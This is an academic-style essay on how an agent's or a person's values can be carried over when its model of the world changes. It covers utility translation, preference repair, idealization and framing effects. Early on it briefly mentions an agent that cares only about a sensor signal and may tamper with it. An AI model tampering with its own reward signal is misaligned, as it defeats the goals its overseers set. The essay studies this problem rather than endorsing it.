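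Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, since its sensors stay the same. De Blanc rejects this because programmers want the agent to change the world, and an agent that cares only about a signal may tamper with it. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent that revises its beliefs about causes, with utility as one of the variables in the agent's model. The paper calls it reasonable to assume that the agent can always observe this variable, so the goal needs no translation when the model changes. But someone who wants their friends to be happy wants more than a high value for a variable they can observe.

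De Blanc's own method translates the utility function from the old model to the new one:

1. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. When the agent acts, the state changes with known probabilities, and each state produces observations with known probabilities. The possible actions and observations are the same in both models.
2. A map φ gives, for each new state, the probabilities that it corresponds to each old state. A second map, ψ, goes from old states to new ones.
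3. To test the maps, translate a new state into the old model, take an action there, and translate the result back. This should match the new model's own prediction. The same test runs in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar observations.
4. A search program adjusts φ and ψ to make the total mismatch as small as possible.
5. Each new state gets the average utility of the old states it corresponds to, weighted by φ.

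If T₀ and T₁ are the tables of transition probabilities for an action in the old and new models, step 3 requires that

ψT₀φ ≈ T₁ and φT₁ψ ≈ T₀.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can move left or right, can see whether it is at either end, and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end with the corresponding old end, the second square with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It matched the middle square with the old second and third squares about equally. The right end therefore gets a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as one would hope.

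If the four old squares had utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the averaging would give the five new ones utilities of 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. Suppose instead that each old square turns out to consist of ten smaller ones, and the map sends all ten to the square they came from. An agent that wanted to go as far right as possible would be indifferent between the last ten squares because they all inherit the same utility, though most people would expect it to keep moving right.

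### When two maps fit equally well

De Blanc requires the maps to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of the states. This creates a problem when a model is symmetrical.

Suppose a hallway leads with equal probability to one of two rooms, and the agent can never leave the room it enters. The rooms look alike, but the agent assigns a utility of 1 to the left room and 0 to the right one. It then adopts a new model with the same structure. Matching left with left fits perfectly, but so does matching left with right. If the search settles on the swap, the agent will prefer the room it used to dislike. (A map that matches each new room half with each old one fits worse, because it implies that an agent in one room might later turn up in the other.)

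With better data, swapping the rooms can even fit the old probabilities more closely than leaving them in place. Suppose the old model gave a 60% chance of reaching the good room, and the agent learns that the chance is really 45%. The bad room's chance is now 55%, which is closer to the good room's old 60%.

People do prefer one thing to another even when they can't tell the two apart. They would rather own an original painting than a perfect copy, and they want their friends' affection to be real. These preferences, and De Blanc's wish for goals to concern the world outside the agent, make it hard to accept that an agent should have no preference between two rooms it can't tell apart.

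If the rooms looked different, requiring the two models to predict the same observations would rule out the swap. Information about which room is which would also rule it out. People who revise a theory usually have such information, because the evidence for the new theory also shows how its terms relate to the old ones.

niplav points out another limit, which concerns the preferences the method can represent. Suppose an agent has three days and two places, home and the seaside. It can go to the seaside, come back and stay at home, or it can stay at home first and then make the trip. Both plans contain the same three moves. If each move has a fixed value and the agent adds them up, the plans must be equally good, so it can't prefer going early. The method is also too slow for large models, as de Blanc acknowledges.

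### Carrying preferences over by degrees

niplav's alternative requires someone to say in advance how the old outcomes relate to the new ones, but it can start from any ranking, including a ranking of whole plans. It applies the formula for dividing a comparison's weight among the parts of an outcome, where each share is the degree to which an old outcome became a new one. A repair procedure such as HodgeRank then resolves any conflicts.

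Coherent preferences can become cyclic in the process. Suppose a traveller ranks Italy first, then France, Portugal and Norway, and every preference has a strength of 1. The travel agency replaces the countries with types of holiday:

| Old outcome | New outcomes |
|---|---|
| Italy | 0.6 mountains, 0.4 coast |
| France | 1 countryside |
| Portugal | 1 coast |
| Norway | 0.5 mountains, 0.5 fjords |

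Coast beats mountains where an Italian or Portuguese coast compares with Norwegian mountains, which gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.7. Mountains beat coast where Italian mountains compare with a Portuguese coast, which gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The other comparisons work in the same way:

| Preference | Support | Opposition | Net strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countryside over coast | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Coast over mountains | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
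| Mountains over countryside | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Fjords lose to mountains, countryside and coast, but those three form a cycle. The traveller did nothing incoherent. Two rankings tie for overruling the least total strength of preference, one with mountains first and the other with countryside first and mountains third. HodgeRank ranks countryside first, then mountains, then coast, which matches neither.

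The cycle arises because the traveller supplied a ranking without meaningful distances, so Italy beats Norway by no more than it beats France. If the preference strengths are differences in utility, no cycle can appear, because the net preferences then rank each new outcome by the average utility of the old outcomes that went into it. With utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four countries, countryside averages 2, mountains 1.64, coast 1.57 and fjords 0. An agent that has utilities should therefore carry them over, not just the ranking.

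Even then, HodgeRank can put outcomes in the wrong order. Suppose Italy has a utility of 3, France 2.5 and Portugal 0, and Italy turns out to be half Rome and half Florence. Each city now beats France by 0.25 instead of 0.5, and Portugal by 1.5 instead of 3, while France still beats Portugal by 2.5. HodgeRank gives France 0.5 and each city about 0.44, so France comes first, although the traveller preferred Italy and the preferences were consistent. Splitting Italy halved the strength of its comparisons, and HodgeRank treats them as weaker preferences. Dividing each net strength by the total shares that went into the two outcomes would restore the original distances.

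### Does it matter when the agent repairs its preferences?

niplav's proof that repairing after every shift and repairing once at the end can differ under HodgeRank uses an agent that prefers *a* to *b* with a strength of 1:

1. In the first shift, *a* becomes *d* to a degree of 0.28, while *b* becomes *c* to a degree of 0.57 and *e* to a degree of 0.43. The agent now prefers *d* to *c* by 0.16 and *d* to *e* by 0.12.
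2. In the second shift, *d* disappears. *c* becomes *f* to a degree of 0.014, and *e* becomes *f* to a degree of 0.34 and *g* to a degree of 0.66.
3. If the agent has waited, every preference it had involved *d*, so it is indifferent between *f* and *g*.
4. If it ran HodgeRank after the first shift, it inferred a preference for *e* over *c* of 0.04. It therefore ends up preferring *g* to *f* by about 0.0004.

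The proof is correct, but the inferred preference has no basis in what the agent wanted. *c* and *e* are parts of *b*, and *e* loses to *d* by less than *c* does only because *e* is the smaller part. The same distortion put France above the Italian cities.

Timing can matter much more than this. Suppose the travel agency next drops its countryside and fjord holidays. A traveller who had not yet run HodgeRank prefers coast to mountains by 0.1, but one who ran it before the change ranked mountains above coast and will keep that order.

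niplav's conjecture that some other procedure avoids this is trivially true, since a procedure could make the agent indifferent between everything. The holiday example rules out most useful procedures. Suppose that when only two outcomes remain, the procedure ranks them according to the net preference between them. If the agency drops all but two of countryside, coast and mountains, a traveller who waited will rank the remaining pair as the cycle does. A traveller who repaired earlier already had a ranking of all three, and no ranking agrees with the cycle on every pair. So for at least one pair, the two travellers will disagree. (The argument allows starting preferences whose strengths are not differences in utility, as niplav's example with animals does.)

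An agent can still make the timing irrelevant by storing its original preferences and carrying them through all the shifts again whenever its model changes. It can use a repaired ranking for decisions in the meantime, as long as it doesn't treat that ranking as its new starting point. But with this approach, some of its later choices may contradict earlier ones.

### Values that no longer fit together

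niplav's degrees have to come from somewhere, and de Blanc's method uses no information about what anyone wants. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, add such information in the form of human feedback. In their model, a person judges an event by its features. Each feature has a strength and a value to the person, and the person's rating is the sum of strength times value.

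In one of their examples, a child called Alice rates four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Only one set of values fits all four ratings: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for a non-linear plot, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons.

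An AI system may describe stories in different terms from Alice's. Lang and Forré prove that it can still represent her values if each of her features is a weighted sum of the system's own features. The same sums must hold for her beliefs about the stories she sees, even if those beliefs are wrong. If only one set of values in the system's terms then fits her ratings, the system can learn her values without knowing her list of features. This would also solve the problem of the two rooms if someone who could tell the rooms apart rated them.

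The condition fails for some concepts. If Alice likes stories that are both scary and funny, but not stories that are only one or the other, no weighted sum of scariness and funniness represents her taste, so the system would need a separate feature for the combination. The results are theoretical, but Lang and Forré see a promising parallel in research on language models, where tools called sparse autoencoders translate internal states into features that people can interpret.

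Feedback can also fail to determine what a person values. In another of their examples, a person rates pieces of code without noticing that one contains a security flaw. The ratings would be the same whatever the person thought of security flaws, so a system could conclude that flaws are good. One more rating, for code with a flaw that the person does notice, settles the question.

The same gap opens when features that have always occurred together stop doing so, which Stuart Armstrong calls model splintering. *"Generalised" models* gives the example of a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, who could be loyal to Croatia, communism and Yugoslavia without having to choose. If they value a world that serves all three causes at 3, each cause might be worth 1 to them, or Yugoslavia might be worth 3 and the others nothing. Once Yugoslavia broke up, these valuations called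 for very different choices.

Armstrong's *Technical model refinement formalism* describes a model by its features, the environments it covers and a probability distribution. The aim is to study the step from one imperfect model to the next without first describing a perfect one. This is more practical than translating preferences into final physics, which the nationalist didn't need in order to decide what to do about Croatia. But the example also shows that splintering doesn't require a new ontology, since the world changed and the nationalist's concepts may have been perfectly good.

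An AI system that notices such a split could ask people what they want. Arbital warns that the problem may then recur in another form, because the system must still identify whom to ask. If it defines its programmers as objects made of carbon atoms, and its new model of the world contains only quantum fields, it can no longer identify them either.

### Keeping the old picture

Few people have had to rebuild their values after learning that the world consists of particles. Wei Dai argues in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) that this is because people mostly keep their old ontology. In everyday life they divide the world into themselves, other people and inanimate matter, and they treat pain as a property of a person, much like a label. When physics is useful, they apply its formulas to particular problems without otherwise changing how they see the world.

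Dai compares this with a robot that collects loose change around a house. The robot's goals concern coins and furniture, so it crashes when a prankster replaces its model of the world with particle physics. People avoid this problem because they never have to decide which arrangements of particles count as pain or as themselves. Dai considers this way of coping clever but doubts that it will last, because it gives no guidance in a future where someone might have a vast number of copies, or where minds merge into groups with no clear boundaries.

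People disagree about whether anyone ever goes through a full ontological crisis. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* cites a believer's loss of faith as a clear example. Dai disagrees, arguing that a world of people and matter is much like a world of gods, people and matter in which the number of gods is zero. A reader of Dai's essay replied that this overlooks how the believer's preferences were ranked. If avoiding God's displeasure always took priority, the believer's other preferences may rarely have decided anything. After the loss of faith, the believer's choices depend on those other preferences for the first time, and the preferences may turn out to be vague or contradictory.

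Dai's *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans* (2019) adds that people's preferences have gaps even within their everyday model of the world, which is the partial utility function problem. Dai can only answer "I don't know" when asked to value an outcome involving an unimaginably large number of people. A gamble with even a small chance of such an outcome has no expected utility, so maximizing expected utility can't rank it against other options. Dai suspects the real situation is worse, because people may give an essentially random answer instead of admitting they have none.

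Translating utilities into the new model would spread these gaps. Under de Blanc's method, a new state has no utility if it has, say, a 10% chance of corresponding to an old state without one. The agent could avoid this by filling the gaps before the shift, but it would then be translating values it had made up.

People may also store values outside anything that resembles a utility function. Some of their decisions follow from a social role, such as "environmentalist" or "academic". According to Dai, someone who decides to judge actions only by their consequences tends to assume that the part of them that weighs consequences already contains all their values. If it doesn't, they lose the values that came from the role.

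### Rescuing the utility function

Yudkowsky thinks that new knowledge about what things are made of should, by default, leave people's values unchanged. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* explains the idea with an imaginary species that values warmth for its own sake. Its scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Yudkowsky recommends that the species conclude that heat was always this motion and go on valuing it, rather than despair that the universe contains no real heat.

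The rule is easy to apply when an old concept matches one thing in the new theory, but it gives less guidance when the concept splits. If the species had valued the heat of fires and the heat of chilli peppers as a single quality, and then learned that the two have little in common, it could go on valuing both as before, or it could reasonably come to feel differently about one of them.

Arbital's entry on ontology identification finds the same difficulty in real moral questions. A machine that values carbon will have to decide whether carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons, counts. People who value persons face a similar question about chimpanzees, which have some human mental abilities but lack others. Redefining "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities answers that question, so the translation is a moral decision. None of the methods that match models by their structure can make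 that decision on neutral grounds.

The history of a belief complicates the rule further. Suppose the species had first believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and had built a moral theory around the fluid. When it learns that caloric doesn't exist, it could value the nearest thing to a fluid, perhaps electricity, or it could return to its original feelings about warmth and attach them to moving particles. Yudkowsky prefers the second option in this case because the moral theory came from a factual mistake. The choice resembles the one between translating a repaired ranking and translating the original preferences, and here too the results differ.

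It is less clear what to do about theories that don't rest on such a mistake. Yudkowsky imagines Alice, who believes in private property and then wonders whether anyone can own atoms. She could extend her theory to atoms or start again from her feelings about ownership and reward. Starting again might discard principles that people reached through argument and now value highly, such as rights for all thinking beings, but keeping every theory that can be stretched to fit might preserve many that are confused or cruel. Yudkowsky leaves open which theories to keep.

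Coherence alone also can't justify the proposal, because a member of the species who stops caring about warmth has coherent preferences, and so does one who values moving particles. Yudkowsky accepts this and appeals to the intuitions of people who are still undecided, most of whom would rather keep their values than lose them. He also accepts that the argument is in a sense circular, since it uses the word "should" to defend keeping concepts like "should". Dai's doubts are harder to answer. Evolution built our everyday picture of the world piece by piece, so there may be no principled way to translate it, and people who dislike arbitrary moral rules may not accept an arbitrary translation.

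## Do fuller information and longer reflection remove the dependence on description?

Comparing two models of the world can't settle whether someone who values warmth should go on to value moving particles. Idealization leaves this decision to a version of the person who knows more and reasons better. If that version would recognize that two descriptions refer to the same outcome, it shouldn't matter which description the actual person started with.

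### What the improved person knows

Philosophers developed idealization mainly as an account of what is good for someone. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a person who has never tasted pineapple and has no desire to, but would love it. Pineapple may well be good for this person, so full-information accounts rely on what people would want if they knew what each option was like.

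In Richard Brandt's version, published in 1979, people bring the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, and the desires that survive are the rational ones. Peter Railton's 1986 version adds an adviser, who is the same person with full information, considering their actual situation. As Shemmer puts it in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), something is good for me if my adviser would want me to want it. The adviser knows more, but the actual person's circumstances stay fixed. An adviser who knows every street in Rome has no use for a map, but would want a visitor to want one. David Lewis asked in 1989 what people would desire to desire if they imagined the options as fully as possible. According to Sobel, Lewis requires people to imagine the options accurately, but not to know every fact.

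All three accounts start from the person's own desires and improve what the person knows or imagines. Extrapolated volition, the idea behind Yudkowsky's proposal, also changes how people think and what they are like. In an example from LessWrong's entry, a friend asks for orange juice, but the fridge contains only lemonade, so you bring lemonade. The same method can give people more time to consider arguments, or a clearer view of their own motives. Someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, might stop after seeing how much of the campaign came from bitterness towards people who wear them. The method excludes influences that change people's minds without an argument that is valid by their own standards, such as a pattern of pixels that hacks the brain.

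Yudkowsky also includes people's wishes about their own character. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If Fred felt less hatred, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

Three measures show how far to trust an extrapolated wish. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is. Muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now.

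Coherent extrapolated volition, the version for humanity as a whole, also models people as growing up together, and acts only where their extrapolated wishes agree. The strength and clarity of a preference count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing about something specific. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wants the AI system running the procedure to call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

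### Does an informed person see through every frame?

More information helps people who have misunderstood equivalent wordings. For example, a reader who takes "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200 can learn that the number is exact. Arithmetic also helps, as it did when Tversky and Kahneman showed people the totals of combined gambles. An idealized person who checked what each description meant and did the sums would avoid these mistakes.

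But people who know that two descriptions are equivalent don't always value them equally, as the ratings of "85% lean" and "15% fat" beef showed. Bermúdez (2022) argues in *Rational framing effects* that frames can work through reflection in complicated situations, by drawing attention to particular aspects of a decision. Agamemnon already knows that obeying Artemis and murdering his daughter are the same act, so learning another fact wouldn't help him.

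Information also doesn't settle how to divide outcomes. A fully informed traveller could list Italy as one outcome or list Rome and Florence as two. Both lists are accurate, and no further fact about Italy determines whether to count its comparisons once or twice. The traveller might avoid counting by thinking about the holidays until a ranking emerged, but that ranking could depend on the concepts the traveller used or the order in which considerations came up.

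### Comparing whole lives

An idealized person has to know what each option would be like, and the options include whole lives. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this requirement makes the approach unworkable. A description may not convey what it is like to live a life, so the idealized person might have to live it. Someone who lived all the possible lives in turn would carry memories from one into the next, and a person who remembers thousands of kisses cannot find out what a first kiss would be like. Forgetting each life before starting the next would avoid this problem, but the person would then judge each life from within it, and the judgments might conflict.

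Norlin (1995), in *Review of Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, summarizes two related objections by Connie Rosati. One is that people may not care what their adviser wants. For example, a woman might upset her friends by pointing out their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how the friends feel. But if the woman lacks empathy, she may care no more about the adviser's wish that she be kinder than someone who hates chocolate cares about a chocolate lover's advice.

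Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist. Choosing between a life of close attention to others and one of stubborn insensitivity means deciding which sensibilities to develop, whereas choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream leaves a person's tastes as they were. Someone who could fully appreciate both lives would be so changeable that they would have no character of their own on which to base a preference.

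Don Loeb added the more practical concerns that learning enough would take lifetimes and that people's judgments of what is good may keep changing as more information comes in. The order and manner of presentation matter even for ice cream. As Sobel describes in the 2009 paper, careful testers vary the order of the flavours and have people cleanse their palates between them. Nobody knows how to control for these effects when people compare lives.

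These objections are weaker against less ambitious forms of idealization. Norlin notes that Rosati doesn't prove that the adviser is impossible, and that an account could require only as much information as the person could have. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, argues that people's ideals are part of their motivations. On that view, a blunt person who would like to be kinder already cares about some of what a kinder adviser would recommend. In *Against utilitarianism*, gwern objects that Sobel's argument requires an idealized person who never errs, a standard no moral system could meet. A reader of gwern's essay suggests that if some informed versions of a person prefer one life and others prefer another, the two lives may be incomparable.

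In another reply, Stephen Campbell has the informed person compare lives in pairs and use a point system to resolve ties and cycles. The result can then depend again on how the outcomes are listed. If a life earns a point for each life it beats, adding a slightly different version of one life can change the order of the others, as copying an outcome does in HodgeRank.

The actual person must also be able to understand the advice. Shemmer argues that my adviser can reasonably want me to want only what I could rationally come to want, which depends on what the adviser could reliably convey to me. If I lack the concepts to draw a distinction, I may be unable to follow advice that relies on it. My starting ontology could therefore limit what the adviser can recommend.

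### Why trust the improved person?

David Enoch asked in 2005 why a theory that bases value on people's desires should idealize them. We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right, so a fresh battery couldn't make it more accurate. If people's desires determine what is good for them, correcting those desires can't bring them closer to an independent truth about what is good.

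Sobel replies that the independent facts idealization aims at are facts about what an option would be like, not about its value. A desire that rests on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, not a desire for that option. Enoch responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that desire-based theories do require idealization, but not the kind most of their supporters use.

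Sobel's reply is a good reason to correct false beliefs, including the belief that two equivalent wordings describe different outcomes. It helps less when two accurate descriptions lead to different desires, because neither desire then rests on a false belief and there is no independent standard to check them against.

### How the order of questions changes the answer

Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, model a person who considers a series of propositions one at a time. The person has an initial disposition towards each proposition, which is the judgment they would make if they considered it alone. They follow two rules:

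1. If the propositions they have already accepted imply the new one, they accept it. If those propositions imply its negation, they accept the negation. Either way, they overrule any initial disposition that conflicts with this.
2. If the accepted propositions imply neither, they follow their initial disposition.

Suppose someone is disposed to accept that chimpanzees are persons (p). They also accept that if chimpanzees are persons, zoos shouldn't keep them (if p then q), but they reject the claim that zoos shouldn't keep chimpanzees (q). Any two of these views are consistent, but the three together are not. The person therefore gives up whichever view they consider last:

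| Order of consideration | Final view |
|---|---|
| p, then "if p then q", then q | Chimpanzees are persons, and zoos shouldn't keep them. |
| q, then "if p then q", then p | Zoos may keep chimpanzees, and chimpanzees aren't persons. |
| p, then q, then "if p then q" | Chimpanzees are persons, but zoos may keep them anyway. |

As with the traveller's cycle, there are three ways to restore consistency, and the person's starting views don't favour any of them.

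Gold and List show that the order can change the answer exactly when the person's dispositions are implicitly inconsistent about the proposition. That is, one consistent set of views they are disposed to accept implies the proposition, and another implies its negation. The proof that such inconsistency lets the order change the answer is short. If the person starts with the first set, they accept each view in it, because nothing they have accepted so far rules it out. They must then accept the proposition. If they start with the second set, they must accept the negation for the same reason.

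In Gold and List's account of the disease problem, the person knows all the relevant facts and is disposed to accept two principles. One is that it isn't worth risking that nobody is saved, and the other is that it is unacceptable to condemn some people to certain death when everyone might live. Describing the outcomes in terms of survivors may bring to mind the first principle, which favours the certain programme, while describing them in terms of deaths may bring to mind the second, which favours the gamble.

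More facts can't help this person, and neither can longer reflection that follows the same rules. Someone who has chosen the certain programme and then considers the principle about certain death must reject it, because it contradicts that choice. Someone who started with the description in terms of deaths must likewise reject the principle about risk. Both end up consistent, but they disagree about the principles as well as the programmes, and neither has a remaining contradiction to prompt further thought.

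Gold and List mention a different rule, under which people keep the new view and revise earlier ones. The order still matters, because people now keep the latest view instead of the earliest. They could avoid this dependence on order by considering all their conflicting views together, but they would then need a way to weigh them, which a repair procedure was supposed to provide.

The model also covers differences in how researchers ask about preferences. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles. In one pair, the first gamble had an 80% chance of winning $2 and a 20% chance of losing $1, and the second had a 20% chance of winning $9 and an 80% chance of losing 50 cents. Both are worth $1.40 on average. In their casino study with similar gambles, 81% of the people who chose the safer gamble put a higher price on the riskier one. People may think first of the chance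 of winning when they choose, and of the size of the prize when they set a price.

For a framing effect to occur in the model, different presentations must also lead people to consider the propositions in different orders. Gold and List think more research is needed on when this happens.

Different starting concepts could have the same effect as different wordings. Someone who first divides the world into persons and things will probably consider early on whether chimpanzees are persons, and may conclude that zoos shouldn't keep them. Someone who first thinks in terms of pets, livestock and zoo animals will probably start with how to treat zoo animals, and may conclude that chimpanzees aren't persons. Concepts can also affect whether a question comes up at all. Someone who uses "person" to mean only a human being may never notice the conflict.

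Careful reflection should help people recognize when two wordings mean the same thing, but it may not remove the influence of the concepts they start with. People can learn new concepts, but they use their existing ones to decide which to adopt.

### Does reflection make people more consistent?

Correcting contradictions one at a time doesn't guarantee the coherent preferences that an idealized person should end up with. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. The agent notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it lowers the value of oranges to match pears. It now prefers bananas to oranges, so the loop still has three strict preferences and one tie. If the agent then lowers pears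 to match apples, the tie moves again and the loop remains. Grace thinks such changes are probably rarer than ones that make an agent more coherent, but isn't sure.

It is also unclear what reason an incoherent agent has to reform. The essay *Do incoherent entities have stronger reason to become more* describes someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. This person is in effect indifferent between $1 and $2, so losing a dollar in a money pump doesn't matter by their own standards.

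One reader replied that people can also prefer to reduce contradictions among their other preferences. In the reader's example, a person can win five lovely plates, the same five plus ten ugly ones, or five ordinary plates. The person prefers the fifteen plates to the five lovely ones because there are more of them, the ordinary plates to the fifteen because their average quality is higher, and the lovely plates to the ordinary ones for the same reason. If the person had to pay for each swap, they would soon notice that they had the same plates as three swaps ago and less money, and they would stop. Stopping prevents further losses, but it doesn't show which of the three preferences to give up.

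Stuart Armstrong argues that what counts as consistent depends on people's preferences about their own preferences. Someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose seems to have cyclic preferences. But if they live in Berkeley, work in San Francisco and like to spend weekends in San Jose, it makes sense for them to keep travelling between the three.

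Armstrong's other example is someone who wants a certain amount of company each week. We could call this an error, because they should either want company or not. We could accept it as a preference about weekly amounts. Or we could treat company as a means to feeling connected, which a drug might provide instead. If we call too many desires errors, the person loses most of their preferences. If we accept every desire, passing moods and minor biases become real preferences. If we treat too many as means, only a few simple feelings remain. We can't use consistency to choose between these approaches, because each can produce consistent preferences. In Armstrong's view, the choice depends on which desires the person wants to keep.

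### Choosing among possible selves

People's wishes about their desires can also conflict or change as they reflect. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that one person could become many different idealized selves, and that there may be no fact about which is the right one. Suppose a novel with no falsehoods or logical errors regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would change them too. Before reading it, the altruist might call it brainwashing, but afterwards they would think it had shown them a better way to live. Anyone describing this person's idealized self has to decide whether that self has read the novel.

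Carlsmith considers several ways to choose a procedure for idealizing someone. We could look for a procedure that is best regardless of what the person thinks, such as giving them full information. But information alone doesn't resolve conflicts between basic values, and the order in which the person learns things may affect what they conclude. We could use the procedure the person actually prefers, but they may be torn between several or choose one by mistake. We could also use the procedure their idealized self would prefer, but this is circular, and it excludes very little, because a brainwashed person may well approve of the brainwashing.

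Carlsmith concludes that people have to choose which of their possible selves to trust, and that they partly create their values by doing so. If that is right, the result of idealization depends on a choice that the person's existing preferences don't settle, so idealization isn't a neutral way to repair those preferences.

Even so, the possible selves may agree about many things. As Carlsmith points out, few of them are likely to want to eat as many bricks as they can, so the actual person can still treat such a preference as a mistake. Yudkowsky's proposal to keep options open where the spread is large also allows for several possible selves. But agreement among possible selves is evidence that a preference doesn't depend on the description only if they started from different concepts. If twenty versions of the traveller all think about holidays by country and agree on Italy, their agreement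 doesn't show what they would have chosen if they had thought about cities.

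## Can any procedure give the same answer under every description?

Twenty versions of the traveller may agree on Italy only because they all use the same list of outcomes, which describes holidays by country. The choice of list wouldn't matter if a repair procedure returned the same ranking from every list. For some preferences, no procedure can do this without outside help.

### The price of invariance

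Suppose the traveller prefers Italy to France, France to Portugal and Portugal to Italy, all equally strongly. If we rename Italy as France, France as Portugal and Portugal as Italy, each preference turns into another one on the list, so the set of three doesn't change. A rule that treats outcomes alike must therefore return a result that the renaming doesn't change either. A ranking with Italy first doesn't qualify, because the renaming puts France first. The rule can return a three-way tie, a set of rankings in which each country comes first once, or nothing, but it can't pick a winner.

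Splitting Italy into Rome and Florence makes the list asymmetrical, and minimal-edit repair then puts Portugal first. If splitting an outcome must not affect the order of the countries, they have to stay tied after this split and every other one. A rule that treats outcomes alike and is unaffected by splitting can therefore never break the cycle, whichever list it starts from. Voting rules that satisfy composition consistency behave this way because they choose between groups of clones before choosing within them.

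Such a rule may also throw away real evidence. If the traveller carefully compared Rome with Paris one day and Florence with Paris the next, two answers in favour of Italy are probably more reliable than one. But a rule that uses only the comparisons can't distinguish them from a single answer listed twice.

The argument depends on the symmetry of the cycle. If the three preferences have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, renaming the countries changes the list, and a rule can overrule the weakest preference without favouring any country by name. If the strengths are equal, something other than the three comparisons has to break the tie.

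### Values that don't depend on the division

In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the things people value are propositions, which are statements that can be true or false. "I go to Italy" and "it rains in Rome" are both propositions. Suppose p₁, p₂ and so on are incompatible ways for p to be true, and between them they cover every way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Jeffrey's equation for the desirability of p as

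Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ given p).

For example, suppose an Italian holiday could be in Rome or Florence and could be dry or wet:

| | Dry | Wet |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | Probability 0.3, desirability 10 | Probability 0.3, desirability 6 |
| Florence | Probability 0.2, desirability 5 | Probability 0.2, desirability 0 |

Averaging over the four cells gives Italy a desirability of 5.8. If we divide Italy by city instead, Rome is worth 8 and Florence 2.5, and the average is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 5.8. If we divide it by weather, a dry holiday is worth 8 and a wet one 3.6, and the average is again 5.8.

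Splitting an outcome makes no difference because the probabilities of the parts add up to that of the whole. Dividing a comparison's weight among the parts had the same effect in minimal-edit repair, but an analyst had to choose the shares, whereas here they come from the traveller's own beliefs. The equation also handles categories that cut across countries, such as "coast", as long as the traveller has beliefs about how likely each holiday is to be coastal.

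One of the axioms behind the equation is Averaging. If p and q can't both be true, "p or q" can't be better than both or worse than both. This makes some framing effects incoherent. The traveller discussed earlier preferred Italy to France, but Paris to both Rome and Florence, while knowing that these were the only cities on offer. Italy can't be more desirable than both Rome and Florence. Since both are less desirable than Paris, the only French city on offer, Italy must be less desirable than France.

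The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s that preferences meeting Averaging and several other conditions can be represented by desirabilities and probabilities that obey Jeffrey's equation. The theorem assumes that every proposition can be divided into finer ones, so there is no most detailed level of outcomes. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues on this basis that an agent can value tables, chairs or people directly, without a utility function over complete physical descriptions of the universe. A reviewer of the essay agreed that changing ontologies are a real problem but saw only a hint of a solution in this argument. A full solution would have to explain what language the propositions are in and how observations change their desirability.

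Bolker's theorem also assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, so it doesn't apply to a cycle. Averaging can reveal a conflict between the traveller's views on countries and cities, but it doesn't show which view to change. Any of the rankings that break the cycle would satisfy Jeffrey's equation.

Even coherent preferences may not reveal the probabilities in the equation. Suppose the traveller thinks Rome and Florence equally likely and values them at 1 and −1, with every other desirability between these. We can multiply the probability of each proposition by 1 + Des/2 and divide its desirability by the same factor. Rome is now three times as likely as Florence, and the two are worth 2/3 and −2, but every preference stays the same. An analyst who wants to use the traveller's probabilities as weights therefore has to ask about beliefs as well as preferences.

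### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage's theory, which economists generally prefer to Jeffrey's, separates outcomes from states of the world. An outcome has to include everything that affects its value. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so "lemonade" must become "lemonade in hot weather". But the theory also requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including one that assigns "lemonade in hot weather" to a state in which the weather is cold. More detailed outcomes lead to more of these impossible options. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* counts this in favour of Jeffrey's theory, which doesn't require people to rank them.

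It is also hard to say when the description of an outcome is detailed enough. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, remarked that a cash prize is largely a lottery ticket, because nobody knows what will become of a person who receives a thousand dollars. An analyst has to stop dividing outcomes somewhere and work within what Savage called a small world.

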